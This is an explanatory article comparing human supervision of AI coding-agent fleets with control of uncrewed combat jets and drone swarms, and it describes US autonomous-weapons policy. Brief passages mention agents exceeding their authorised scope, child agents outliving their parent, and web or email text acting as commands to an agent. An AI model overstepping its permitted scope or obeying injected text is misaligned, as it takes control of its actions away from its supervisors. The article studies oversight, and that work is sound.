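# Human Supervision of AI Agent Fleets and the Lessons of Crewed-Uncrewed Aircraft Teams

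## What it means to supervise many semi-autonomous machines

In supervisory control, a person sets a machine's goals, monitors its progress and steps in when it goes wrong, while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. Engineers developed the idea for spacecraft, undersea vehicles and industrial plants. It now matters to air forces, which are buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside their fighters, and to programmers, who run language models by the dozen to write software.

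In October 2026, an F-22 fighter pilot sent broad tactical instructions to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet whose onboard software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, ExecutiveGov reported.

Earlier that year Jarred Sumner, the engineer behind a JavaScript toolkit called Bun, moved the program from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, by directing many copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes four separate working copies of the code, each with 16 Claudes writing and saving changes in parallel. These 64 agents got through 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, or roughly three lines a second. Each change had to pass two adversarial reviews, which look for faults, before it went in. At the end none of the code compiled, and Claude spent about 12 more hours working through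 some 1,600 compiler errors, one unit of the code at a time. The account is Sumner's own, and he has a stake in the result. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used a pre-release model for much of the job.

The pilot and Sumner each specified a result, left the steps to the machines, and then had to find out whether the result had been achieved.

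### Between remote piloting and full autonomy

Remote pilots largely fly the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, from a ground station over a radio link. The job occupies the crew throughout. Tyler Gavin, a chief engineer at Anduril, which builds the YFQ-44A, told an aviation conference that his company had deliberately left out the stick and throttle, according to Aerospace America (2026). Operators instead command the new jets by stating an intent. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command explained at the same event that machines take over the procedural tasks so that people can keep their attention for judgement. One operator can then manage several aircraft. A fully autonomous machine is at the opposite extreme from remote piloting and operates with nobody watching it or able to step in.

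Control engineers would describe the middle position as two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, software senses where the jet is, compares that with where it should be and moves the control surfaces, many times a second. The person runs the slower outer loop by giving an order, seeing the result and giving another. Because the outer loop needs attention only now and then, the person can supervise a second machine in the gaps, and perhaps a third. The economic case for supervising many machines depends on those gaps, and so does the maximum number one person can handle (the fan-out).

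Thomas Sheridan, the engineer whose account of supervisory control is the starting point for most later work, divided the supervisor's job into five stages: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. Researchers have begun to test how well this fits AI agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Ma (2026) used observations of 19 experienced developers and their workflow diagrams to identify seven stages connected by loops. Ma then applied the scheme to developers' discussions on Reddit and found people coping with the load in three ways: putting most of their effort into planning, handing some of the supervision to other agents, and turning advice they kept repeating into reusable material. Sumner's adversarial reviews look like an example of handing supervision to agents. Observations of 19 developers and a set of forum posts can show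 what people do, but not whether it works.

*ParallelPilot* (2026) is an interface for running several coding agents at once, built around four of Sheridan's supervisory activities (planning, teaching, monitoring and intervention). Participants in its evaluation found that it helped them coordinate and monitor the agents. Six participants across its two studies described the job in terms of managing people. The comparison is natural but may mislead, because supervising people also depends on relationships, mutual accountability and professional development. *ParallelPilot* acknowledges that it is an open empirical question whether management training makes people better at supervising agents.

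### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers use "the loop" as shorthand for how much control a person has over a machine's actions. A person is *in the loop* when the machine must wait for the person's answer before it acts. A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself and the person can intervene. A person is *out of the loop* when the machine acts and nobody can intervene, either because nobody is watching or because the action is over too quickly.

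Test pilots at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida required their autonomous agents to request permission before every simulated shot, even if the agents had learned their tactics by trial and error (deep reinforcement learning), Aerospace America reports. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* takes the same position on the new jets, stating that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator makes the decision to release a weapon. It also quotes General Dale White saying that the aircraft can carry out the weapon employment sequence autonomously, within parameters that the pilot has set. These statements are compatible because the pilot is in the loop for the decision to fire, and on the loop, or out of it, for the steps that follow.

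The labels therefore apply to particular decisions, and calling a whole aircraft "in the loop" is not very informative. A company might likewise let a coding agent edit files freely but require approval before it deletes a database. In the Bun rewrite, no person could have approved each change at three lines a second, and the published account mentions no human sign-off at that point, so Sumner was on the loop at best.

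Being on the loop also depends on someone watching. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, notes that a continuously running agent acts between human observations. By the time someone notices a problem, the agent may have long since made the choices that caused it, perhaps unobserved. A supervisor can therefore go from on the loop to out of it without anyone deciding on the change.

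### Agents, orchestrators and fleets

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human input. Foster defines an agent by four parts, (*G*, Π, *M*, *E*). *G* is the goal, which may be incomplete or may change. *M* is memory that lasts from one interaction to the next. *E* is the agent's interface with its surroundings, made up of the actions it can take and the observations it can receive. Π is the policy generator, which produces a course of action as the agent works, using the goal, observations, memory and available tools. A language model that only answers single questions does not meet this definition because it has no lasting memory or goal. A robot following a set path does not meet it either, because someone fixed the path beforehand.

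Most of the difficulty for a supervisor comes from Π. Engineers can inspect and test a fixed policy before anyone uses it, but when the machine composes its policy on the spot, they can test only the generator in advance. Foster distinguishes AI agents from classical planners, such as NASA's Remote Agent software, which drew up plans for a spacecraft a quarter of a century ago. A classical planner searches inside a model in which engineers have specified every state and the effect of every action, whereas an AI agent has to work out, while acting, what a tool will do and whether its effect is reversible. The aircraft software seems less open-ended than an AI agent. The Eglin agents ranged from scripted rules to learned tactics, and learned tactics can surprise their designers, but the set of things a jet can do is known before take-off.

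An agent may also be able to do more than its owner has permitted. With access to an email account, it can write to anyone, even if its owner meant it to write only to three colleagues. An agent's *authorised scope* is the set of systems, actions and purposes that its owner has permitted. Ordinary access controls check individual operations, but Foster argues that no existing abstraction represents the kind of permission agents need, which is tied to a goal.

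An *orchestrator* is an AI agent that splits a task, hands the parts to other agents and collects the results. In Sumner's account, Claude resumed the parallel workflows after an interruption, which is something like this role. An *agent fleet* is many AI agents working at the same time under the direction of one person or team, with or without an orchestrator in between. Unlike aircraft in flight, agents can create more agents, so a fleet can grow while it works. A child agent can also keep running after its parent stops, pursuing its own goal.

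### Aircraft that a force can afford to lose

Air forces sort uncrewed aircraft by whether they expect to get them back. A *recoverable* aircraft lands and flies again. An *expendable* one makes a single trip, as a one-way attack drone does. An *attritable* one can come home but is cheap enough for a commander to risk losing it. Which aircraft count as attritable depends on their price and on how fast a force can replace its losses. Senior officers also use the term loosely. In September 2026 General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, combined it with "expendable" when he wondered aloud whether the next batch of jets should be "more attritable/expendable or more exquisite".

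Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes* puts the price of one of the new jets at about $20 million before mission equipment. That is about a fifth of the cost of a fifth-generation fighter such as the F-22, according to the Air Force Secretary's comparisons in AVweb's *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032*. A commander would risk the uncrewed jet first but would still want to avoid losing it.

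The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is the US Air Force's plan to buy such jets in quantity. In June 2026 the service awarded production contracts for two airframes, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44 (a Y in front marks a prototype). It is buying the mission autonomy software separately. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, six vendors hold software contracts, three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) have won funding for a first six-month competition, and the service plans to pick a primary supplier by summer 2027. In June the Air Force expected to have more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September Air Force Secretary Troy Meink set a target of 500 by 2032. The total in MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032*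 also includes 500 aircraft of a cheaper type, the Massed Modular Aircraft. According to the article, Congress had yet to approve the $996.5 million requested for the first CCA purchases. In November Shield AI said its software had flown several CCA in formation and through air-combat tactics beyond visual range, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. At the start of December, Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, reported a missile launch by the General Atomics prototype.

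Buying the software separately from the airframe gives the government the freedom it wants to change suppliers. On one flight in February 2026, Anduril's jet ran a series of test tasks under Shield AI's software, then switched to Anduril's own and repeated them. But a pilot who has learned how a jet tends to behave has partly learned how its software behaves, and some of that knowledge may go out of date with the next update. People who supervise AI agents face the same problem whenever a developer replaces the underlying language model.

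Loss is a different problem with AI agents. An agent is close to expendable because its owner can start another copy, although Foster notes that ending one can throw away what it has learned and any plan in progress. The larger problem is that an agent's effects, such as money it has spent, remain after it is gone.

### What a supervisor has to keep

Anyone responsible for a group of semi-autonomous machines must be able to direct them, know what they are doing, intervene, and recover when something has gone wrong. Each order must include limits, so that a machine free to choose its own method does not choose one its supervisor would have forbidden.

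Flight testers have put much of their effort into keeping the pilot informed. At Eglin, an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two uncrewed XQ-58s in a two-against-two engagement, mainly to study the pilot's workload and *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The team recommended ways for a cockpit to display what the autonomous software is doing and what it is about to do. Major Trent McMullen, who described the test, also wants to be able to question the agents after a mission, as instructors question pilots in a debrief, which is hard when the agent is an opaque learned model.

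To intervene, a supervisor needs a working channel, enough time, and a command that reaches every machine concerned. Reaching every machine is much harder in a fleet whose members have started agents the supervisor doesn't know about than it is with two jets. Recovery deals with whatever intervention came too late to prevent, for example by bringing home a damaged or silent aircraft or restoring a company's records. The four powers also depend on one another, since a supervisor can't stop something they don't know about.

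Habits formed with aircraft may not carry over to AI agents. The F-22 pilot had one uncrewed jet and the Eglin test had as many crewed aircraft as uncrewed ones, while Sumner had 64 agents. A weapon release is a distinct event, so designers can put a check before it, but an agent's most damaging command may look like all its others. An agent also uses the same model to read its orders and to read web pages and emails, so a stranger's text can work as a command. Aircraft designers worry about spoofed communications too, but a jet does not treat what it observes around it as orders.

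On the other side, Foster counts supervisory control among the older fields that computer scientists need to extend, not replace, to deal with agents, and Ma's seven stages are recognisably a reworking of Sheridan's five. Software also has some advantages. An engineer can record everything an agent does, run it on a copy of the real system, or restore yesterday's version of the files, whereas an air force cannot restore a crashed jet. The question is which of the air forces' arrangements for directing, watching, stopping and recovering uncrewed aircraft still work for software.

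## How orders are given to aircraft and to AI agents

People give orders to uncrewed jets by making selections on a display, and to fleets of AI agents by writing a few sentences of English. Software fills in whatever the person left out and carries out the order by moving the jet's control surfaces or, for AI agents, by editing files, changing databases or spending money. Air forces and software developers have made different choices about how much to leave out and when the person sees what the software has added.

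### From the cockpit to the control surfaces

In the October 2026 flight, the F-22 pilot served as an airborne "quarterback", as Stassis reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026). The YFQ-44A's own software worked out how to carry out the orders. The Air Force has not described the manoeuvres, the simulated combat tasks or how the autonomy software works, according to Singsit (2026) in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Shield AI said in November that its Hivemind software had executed the pilot's directives, Defense Daily reported. Knowing the directives themselves would be more informative, because "fly to this point", "patrol this area" and "keep enemy fighters away from me" leave very different amounts of tactical thinking to the jet, though all are high-level compared with moving a stick. Shield AI's formation flight on October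 26 adds little, since the company did not specify how many aircraft or which models took part, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*.

Earlier flights show more clearly how a pilot enters an order. They used the MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics jet drone that has long stood in for future combat aircraft. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force Test* describes a flight in October 2025 in which an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 from a tablet in the cockpit. Lockheed Martin (2025), whose Skunk Works division led the work, spoke of "simple and intuitive interfaces" for single-seat aircraft. But a General Atomics vice president has since admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is really hard. In February 2026 the testers replaced the tablet with government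 autonomy software running on the F-22, paired with a purpose-built pilot interface. The pilot used this interface to order combat air patrols and responses to simulated threats, and could also correct the drone's route by adjusting its waypoints, the coordinates it flies through.

These flights suggest how an order reaches an uncrewed jet. The pilot chooses a task and a place, software on the fighter encodes the choice as a message, and a data link carries it to the jet. Mission autonomy software on the jet then works out a course of action, while separate flight software keeps the aircraft stable and on course. Anduril's jet divided the work this way in February 2026, when its flight software took it to the test airspace before handing control to Hivemind, as Aerospace America reported.

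Orders can also come from the ground. In a test of the other new jet, the YFQ-42A, an operator switched on the autonomy from a ground console and sent the aircraft commands for more than four hours. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* claims that the jet executed them "with high accuracy". Taylor, in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, calls them "mission-level commands" but lists none of them. The test is decent evidence that the system connecting the console to the aircraft can keep working for hours. It provides little evidence about a fighter pilot's job, because the operator did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time.

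In the two-against-two workload test at Eglin, crews had to fight beyond visual range in their own aircraft while directing the XQ-58s. Aerospace America reports no workload figures from the test, but it does report Major McMullen's view that building the AI agents was easier than fitting them to old hardware, data links and requirements written without autonomy in mind. An order can contain only what the cockpit can encode and the data link can carry, so the fighter's age limits what its pilot can order the XQ-58s to do.

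### Plays

A short order can convey a lot if most of its meaning is agreed beforehand. A *play* is a named, rehearsed group behaviour that a supervisor can order with one command and then adjust. The term comes from team sports, where a captain calls out a play's name and the players already know where to run.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this at scale in its OFFSET programme, which sent swarms of small robots into mock towns the US Army uses for training. One of the swarms was CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics), built by a team under Raytheon BBN. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) reports that the CCAST fleet at the final exercise, in November 2021, had 44 ground robots and 139 multi-rotor drones, none costing more than about $3,900. One person, the swarm commander, directed the swarm through a virtual-reality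 headset.

CCAST calls a play a "tactic", and the most common one was surveillance of a building. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how the commander orders it. The commander points a hand controller at a building in a three-dimensional model of the town and asks for surveillance. The tactic requires four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The commander can pick vehicles by call sign, name a label that a group of vehicles shares, or leave the choice to the dispatcher, a central program that selects the nearest unassigned vehicles with the right cameras.

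After that, the drones fly on their own. Each climbs to a randomly assigned altitude, between 25 and 50 metres at the final exercise, and plans its own route. The planning method, RT-RRT\*, grows a tree of randomly chosen candidate paths and keeps revising it as the drone moves. The drone descends near the building to look for printed tags, which stood in for doorways, bombs, people and clues, and then flies back to its launch spot. If it can't find a clear path, it hovers and tries again. If a tactic fails, a synthetic voice announces "Surveil failed" in the commander's headset.

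The commander can give up some precision to issue an order faster. Specifying the tactic and every vehicle gives the most control but takes the longest. Clicking on a building or a vehicle fills in some of the fields, which the commander can then change. Simple commands such as "stop" or "return to launch" take effect at once.

Most tactics came from a mission plan rather than improvised orders. Planners put the plan together before an exercise and refined it in a simulator with virtual vehicles. The software assigned the real vehicles to the plan's roles only after they had powered up. The headset showed the plan as a tree, with gates drawn as red buttons under raised covers. Each gate held back part of the plan until the commander released it. The commander often released one region of the town at a time to reduce the risk of mid-air collisions. The first phase typically gathered information,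 and the commander opened the next when there was something to act on.

Plays save effort by reducing *command complexity*, the number of decisions and actions an operator needs to complete a task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to explain RISE, the other OFFSET swarm. If *n* robots work independently and each needs its own instructions, effort grows in proportion to *n*. It grows faster if the robots must coordinate closely. For example, when two robots push a box by its corners, the operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight. A play moves that coordination into software. Surveying 12 buildings with five drones each involves 60 drone assignments, but the operator gives only 12 orders, or one if a planner has already grouped them.

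RISE builds its plays in layers, as CCAST does. Each tactic is made up of *primitives*, which are simpler robot behaviours that use algorithms such as route planning. People unfamiliar with robotics software can assemble new tactics from the existing parts. At the November 2021 exercise, one user controlled 174 vehicles with RISE. CCAST's two commanders also completed their missions, though they were occasionally overloaded. Both had helped to develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week, so their success doesn't show that a newcomer could do the same.

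Plays that work individually can cause congestion when a commander launches many at once. Brown and Adams studied what happened when the commander launched many building surveillances simultaneously at the start of a shift. Drones blocked one another's paths near the launch zone and had to hover while they replanned, which drained batteries that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes in flight.

### Commander's intent

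A play works when the situation resembles the one rehearsed. For other situations, armies have an older method called commander's intent. The commander states the purpose of an operation and the desired result, so that subordinates can change their actions when the plan no longer fits. Suppose a platoon is ordered to hold a bridge so that a supply column can cross by noon. If the bridge has collapsed, the platoon can look for a ford or warn the column, which it wouldn't know to do if its orders were only to hold the bridge.

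This requires the subordinate to understand the purpose roughly as the commander does, which armies achieve through years of common training. Subordinates must know the limits that nobody repeats, such as the laws of war and the position of the neighbouring unit. They also need the judgement to tell a real change in circumstances from an ordinary difficulty, and the habit of reporting back when they depart from the plan.

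Lieutenant Colonel Borger of Air Combat Command has described the new jets as responding to "intent-based commands", though these may resemble commander's intent mostly in name. According to Aerospace America, his panel distinguished autonomy that follows human intent from artificial intelligence with independent agency, which suggests that people set the goals and the jets choose how to meet them. CCAST certainly worked that way. A surveillance order specified which building the drones should look at but not why. The purpose remained with the commander and in the phases of the plan. A drone with a low battery could hand its job to a fresh one, but when a drone found a clue to the target's whereabouts, the commander decided how to follow it up.

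Language models make it possible to include the purpose in an order. A developer can tell an agent that an update has to be finished before Friday because a sale starts then, and the agent can use this to decide what to postpone. But an agent only partly meets the conditions for commander's intent. It has been trained on a great deal of text about what people generally want, but it usually has no experience of the particular company. If the staff all know never to change the payment system at the end of a quarter, the agent can't take that into account unless someone has written it down where the agent will look. A stated purpose can also seem to justify steps that the supervisor would have forbidden, and agents sometimes exceed their authorised scope. An agent therefore needs explicit limits along with the purpose, even where an experienced officer might not need them.

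### Writing a task for a group of agents

Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, presents a design for giving orders to a group of AI agents through an orchestrator, which depends on distinguishing goals from tasks. A goal is an outcome the user wants, such as a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400. A task is a procedure that might achieve it, such as searching for flights, applying a coupon and checking out. Zhou argues that people should settle the goals with the system before work starts and look at tasks only when something seems wrong.

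The user first describes the job in ordinary language. A goal parser turns the description into a graph of goals and subgoals. It records which must happen in sequence, which can happen in parallel and which depend on a condition, and it puts times and costs into a standard form. It also gives each goal a test that a program can run to check whether the goal has been met. The user sees only the top level at first (for example, flight, hotel and itinerary) but can expand the rest and edit the goals and constraints before work begins.

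Once the user has confirmed the goals, the orchestrator divides the work. It compares each task's requirements with a table of every agent's tools, input and output formats, and past performance. The CCAST dispatcher similarly searches for drones with the right cameras. OrchVis hides the assignment by default to spare the user's attention, but the user can open and change it.

While the agents work, a verifier checks each subgoal against its hard constraints, which the result must satisfy, and its soft ones, which are preferences. It reports whether the goal has been achieved, along with a score:

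*S* = *h*/*H* + λ(*q*/*Q*)

Here *h* is the number of hard constraints satisfied out of *H*, *q* is the number of soft constraints satisfied out of *Q*, and λ sets how much the soft constraints count. Suppose a flight has four hard constraints and two soft ones, and λ is 0.5. An itinerary that satisfies every hard constraint but neither soft one scores 1. An itinerary that breaks one hard constraint, such as the price limit, but satisfies both soft ones scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. A supervisor who ranked options by score would pick the itinerary that breaks a hard constraint, so the yes-or-no report on achievement has to come first.

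If two goals conflict, OrchVis pauses the affected branches, lets the others continue and suggests repairs. In Zhou's example, the outbound flight clashes with an evening show. Zhou left user studies for later work, so there is no evidence yet from OrchVis on whether people catch more misunderstandings this way or approve the goal list without reading it.

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe software that gives the language model a much smaller role. Their company, MSBAI, built it for engineering simulations, satellite tracking and similar work. The language model translates the person's intent into records in a fixed internal format, in which every quantity has a type and a unit. Specialised learned models then propose actions. A separate rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits before it can run, and can veto it however good it otherwise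 looks. A veto of this kind would prevent the trade in the flight example. The person sets the intent and the constraints and keeps the power to override.

Grosvenor and colleagues contrast this with the usual practice of writing limits into an agent's prompt. They argue that controllability requires "a check that can refuse an action", which an instruction to be careful does not provide. The argument is persuasive for limits that someone can state exactly, such as a temperature or a minimum distance, but weaker for vague ones such as "don't annoy the customers". A rules engine also can't enforce a limit that nobody wrote down or that the language model mistranslated.

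### How an order loses meaning on the way

The CCAST dispatcher and an AI orchestrator both translate a person's order into instructions for machines. The dispatcher works from a menu, so its programmers can test each translation in advance, but the commander can order only what is on the menu. An orchestrator accepts any sentence, which makes it far more flexible, but nobody can list beforehand the ways it might misinterpret one.

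Zhou attributes mismatches between the user's goal and the agent's version of it to vague requests and drift in the model's interpretation. To extend the travel example, suppose a woman asks for a trip to San Francisco for under $1,500 and mentions that she will see her sister perform on Friday evening. If the parser records the performance as a goal, the verifier can detect that the flight lands too late. If the parser drops the remark as background, the flight, hotel and itinerary may all pass their tests even though she will miss the performance.

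A budget for a whole job has to apply to the total cost, even after the orchestrator splits the job between agents. Suppose the orchestrator allows $600 for the flight and $900 for the hotel. If the flight costs only $450, the agent booking the hotel has no way to know that another $150 is available, and may report that no suitable hotel exists. If the orchestrator instead gives both agents the full $1,500 limit, each can stay within it while the total reaches $2,000.

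Meaning can also be lost when results come back from the agents. When the evidence for success is a web page or an image, OrchVis uses another language model to turn it into structured data before applying the rules. If that model misreads a "pending" booking as confirmed, OrchVis applies the rules correctly to wrong data.

The parser's errors are the hardest to deal with because it writes both the goal and the test for the goal. If it misunderstands the request, the agents will pursue the wrong result and the verifier will confirm that they have achieved it. The user's review of the goals at the start is the main protection against this, so treating it as a formality is risky. Hiding the division of work carries a similar risk, because it reduces the user's attention to a step where a shared budget can be mishandled.

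Developers could give every agent the original request along with its own part, so that the agent booking the hotel knows about the sister. But the agents might then interpret the whole request differently. Shared limits such as the budget are better kept in one place and enforced by ordinary software. OrchVis doesn't include a user study, so it can't show how often each kind of loss happens in practice.

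### The same order in the air and in software

Orders to drones and to AI agents can have the same structure, a task and a restriction. A commander tells a group of drones to search an area and not to cross a line. A manager at an online shop tells a group of agents to update certain services (the separate programs that make up the shop's website) and not to touch billing.

| Part of the order | "Search this area, do not cross this line" | "Update these services, do not touch billing" |
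|---|---|---|
| What the person specifies | A shape on a map, a boundary and the name of a play | A list of services, the new version and a prohibition in words |
| Who divides the work | A dispatcher, by distance and equipment | An orchestrator, by its reading of the task |
| What the machine works out | Its route and search pattern | Which files to change, which commands to run and in what order |
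| What can enforce the limit | A route planner that rejects paths across the boundary | Withheld passwords or a rules check; otherwise only the wording |
| What counts as finished | The drones have covered the whole area | The services run the new version and pass their tests, and billing works as before |

Engineers have made orders to aircraft precise by expressing most of each order as geometry. CCAST's commander can draw a polygon around the area to search. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a search algorithm that its developers built into STOMP, Raytheon BBN's mission-planning interface for OFFSET. The algorithm uses *ergodic coverage*, in which robots spend time in each part of an area in proportion to its importance. The operator can specify the importance of each part once, regardless of the number of robots, and the robots work out among themselves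 how to cover the area.

Even a line on a map needs some interpretation. CCAST's satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 metres, so a drone that must stay on one side of a line needs a margin. Someone also has to decide whether the drone may point its camera across the line. But an engineer can answer both questions once, when designing the play, and the answers apply to every later order.

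"Touch" is much harder to define. Suppose one of the services shares price-rounding code with billing, and the update changes that code. No agent has opened billing's files, yet the next day's invoices are wrong. Denying the agents access to billing's files and database would not have prevented this. A better order would forbid any change to billing's behaviour and include a test, such as producing the same hundred invoices before and after the update and comparing them.

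The drones' order can be short because the commander and the machines share a map. CCAST's map included the terrain, the buildings and obstacles that people had marked and named. The shop's equivalent would be an up-to-date record of which services depend on which code and data, but many companies don't have a complete one. A good plan for approval would therefore list everything the update will change that billing also uses, so that the manager can see it before deciding what is off limits.

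### Whether agents have a library of plays

Agents already have many reusable instructions. The developers in Ma's study turned advice they kept repeating into reusable material for agents. Sumner's Bun rewrite came closer to a play, because it repeated a set sequence in which some agents rewrote code and others looked for faults in it. OrchVis's table lists each agent's tools and past performance but contains no rehearsed group behaviour.

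A CCAST tactic is a program whose roles, required equipment and stages stay the same, although the drones' routes vary. A language model, by contrast, reads a written procedure afresh each time and may skip or add a step. Replacing the model can also change the result, even if the procedure is unchanged. An agent play therefore has to be tested many times with its instructions, model and tools together, and tested again when any of them changes.

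GURU comes closest to this standard. Its developers train and validate each specialised agent, give it a version number and register it before use. They also report a success rate, which a supervisor would want to see beside a play's name. In simulations of airflow around aircraft shapes new to the system, the share of runs that reached a stable solution rose from under 1 percent to 74 percent, over 100 cases with one attempt each. A supervisor ordering that job can expect about one failure in four. The figure comes from the company itself and applies to a narrow task with a clear test of success. A similar figure for "update these services" would be harder to produce, because every company's services are different.

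OFFSET's congestion problem is a reason to also test agents together. Ten agents might each update a service perfectly when working alone, but interfere with one another when a manager starts them all at once and they need the same test database.

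## Who holds authority and who answers for the result

Several people may be able to send orders to the same drone or AI agent, so a team has to settle whose orders count, and who must explain the result and put it right. Air forces treat these as separate questions. *Control* is the ability to direct a machine at a given moment, and it can pass from one crew to another during a flight. *Command* is a person's lawful authority over an operation, and responsibility comes with it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control. Under that definition, only people can be part of the chain. Software that relays a pilot's order to a jet doesn't gain authority.

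### One controller at a time

STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for drone control systems, defines five levels of interoperability by what a control station can do with an aircraft. The right-hand column below gives a rough equivalent for someone working with an AI agent.

| Level | What the station can do | Rough equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the aircraft's data indirectly, through another station | Read a colleague's summary of the agent's work |
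| 2 | Receive data directly from the aircraft | Read the agent's own log as it works |
| 3 | Control the cameras or other payload | Choose which records the agent examines |
| 4 | Control the flight, except for launch and recovery | Give the agent tasks and change its plan |
| 5 | Control the whole flight, including launch and recovery | Create agents, set their permissions and shut them down |

The levels let crews divide an aircraft's functions among themselves. The crew of a US Army Apache helicopter can watch a drone's video at level 2 or direct its flight at level 4, while the soldiers who launched it remain responsible for landing it. Many stations can receive the video, and one crew can point the camera while another flies, but only one station controls the flight at any moment. Two controllers might give orders that are each sensible, such as climbing above a storm and descending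 beneath it, but that together leave the aircraft inside it. Investigators would then struggle to establish whose order the aircraft had followed.

The levels describe an operator's access to the aircraft, not the aircraft's autonomy, so a fighter pilot who directs an uncrewed jet after someone else has launched it is roughly at level 4, whether the pilot sets every waypoint or only assigns a task.

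Control of long-range drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper has traditionally passed between crews twice in a flight. A launch-and-recovery crew near the runway flies the take-off over a direct radio link, because the delay on a satellite link is tolerable at altitude but dangerous close to the ground. A mission crew, perhaps on another continent, then takes over by satellite and later hands the aircraft back for landing. Automatic take-off and landing is reducing the need for the local crew.

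During a handover, the two crews talk through a checklist and agree on the aircraft's position, fuel and route, and on what it will do if it loses its link. The receiving crew sets its controls to match the aircraft's current state, takes control and confirms that the aircraft responds. The first crew stays ready to take back control until then.

US Customs and Border Protection lost a Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 after a faulty handover between two consoles in the same ground station. The pilot's console had frozen, so the pilot switched control to the other one. A lever there was in the fuel cutoff position, and the engine stopped. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash mainly to the pilot's failure to follow the checklist. Everyone knew who had control, but the new controls didn't match the state of the aircraft. A similar mismatch can occur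 when one person takes over another's agents halfway through a job. The person taking over needs to know what the agents have permission to do, which tasks are unfinished and which requests are waiting for an answer.

### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last revised it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June, NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security. This section describes the 2023 text, which a later revision may change.

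The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean a person must approve every shot. Under the directive, a weapon system is *autonomous* if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A *semi-autonomous* system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

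A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft does not. A pilot who tells an uncrewed jet to attack four fighters shown on a display could therefore be using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the jet chooses its own approach and when to fire. If the pilot tells it to attack any fighter of that model it finds, the jet selects the targets and counts as autonomous.

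An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before operational use. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon can keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface and switch functions off. A substantial change to the algorithms or missions can require a new review, which could affect air forces that plan to replace a jet's autonomy software repeatedly.

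Some weapons don't need this review, including operator-supervised missile defences, which may not have time to wait for the operator's answer. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits.

The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claimed that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when autonomous capabilities are used. That is hard to reconcile with the text, which provides a way to approve weapons that engage targets with no further input. The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons also depends partly on intention. A service could avoid the senior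 review for a jet whose software can choose targets if it intends to use the jet only against targets an operator has selected.

The directive does not cover cyberspace capabilities or unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to a fleet of AI agents that broke into an enemy's computers, however much damage they did.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the definition should explicitly include software that directs many machines. Suppose a program assigns targets to 50 drones, each of which attacks only the target it receives. An inspector who looked at one drone would see a weapon that doesn't choose its target, although no person chose the target either. The present wording may already cover the program and the drones together, since it defines a weapon by what it can do, but CSIS argues that people still read it as a rule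 about drones and munitions. CSIS also suggests that the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include planning software that only recommends targets, which CSIS's own proposed definition would exclude. Just Security would rather tighten the existing definitions than overhaul them completely.

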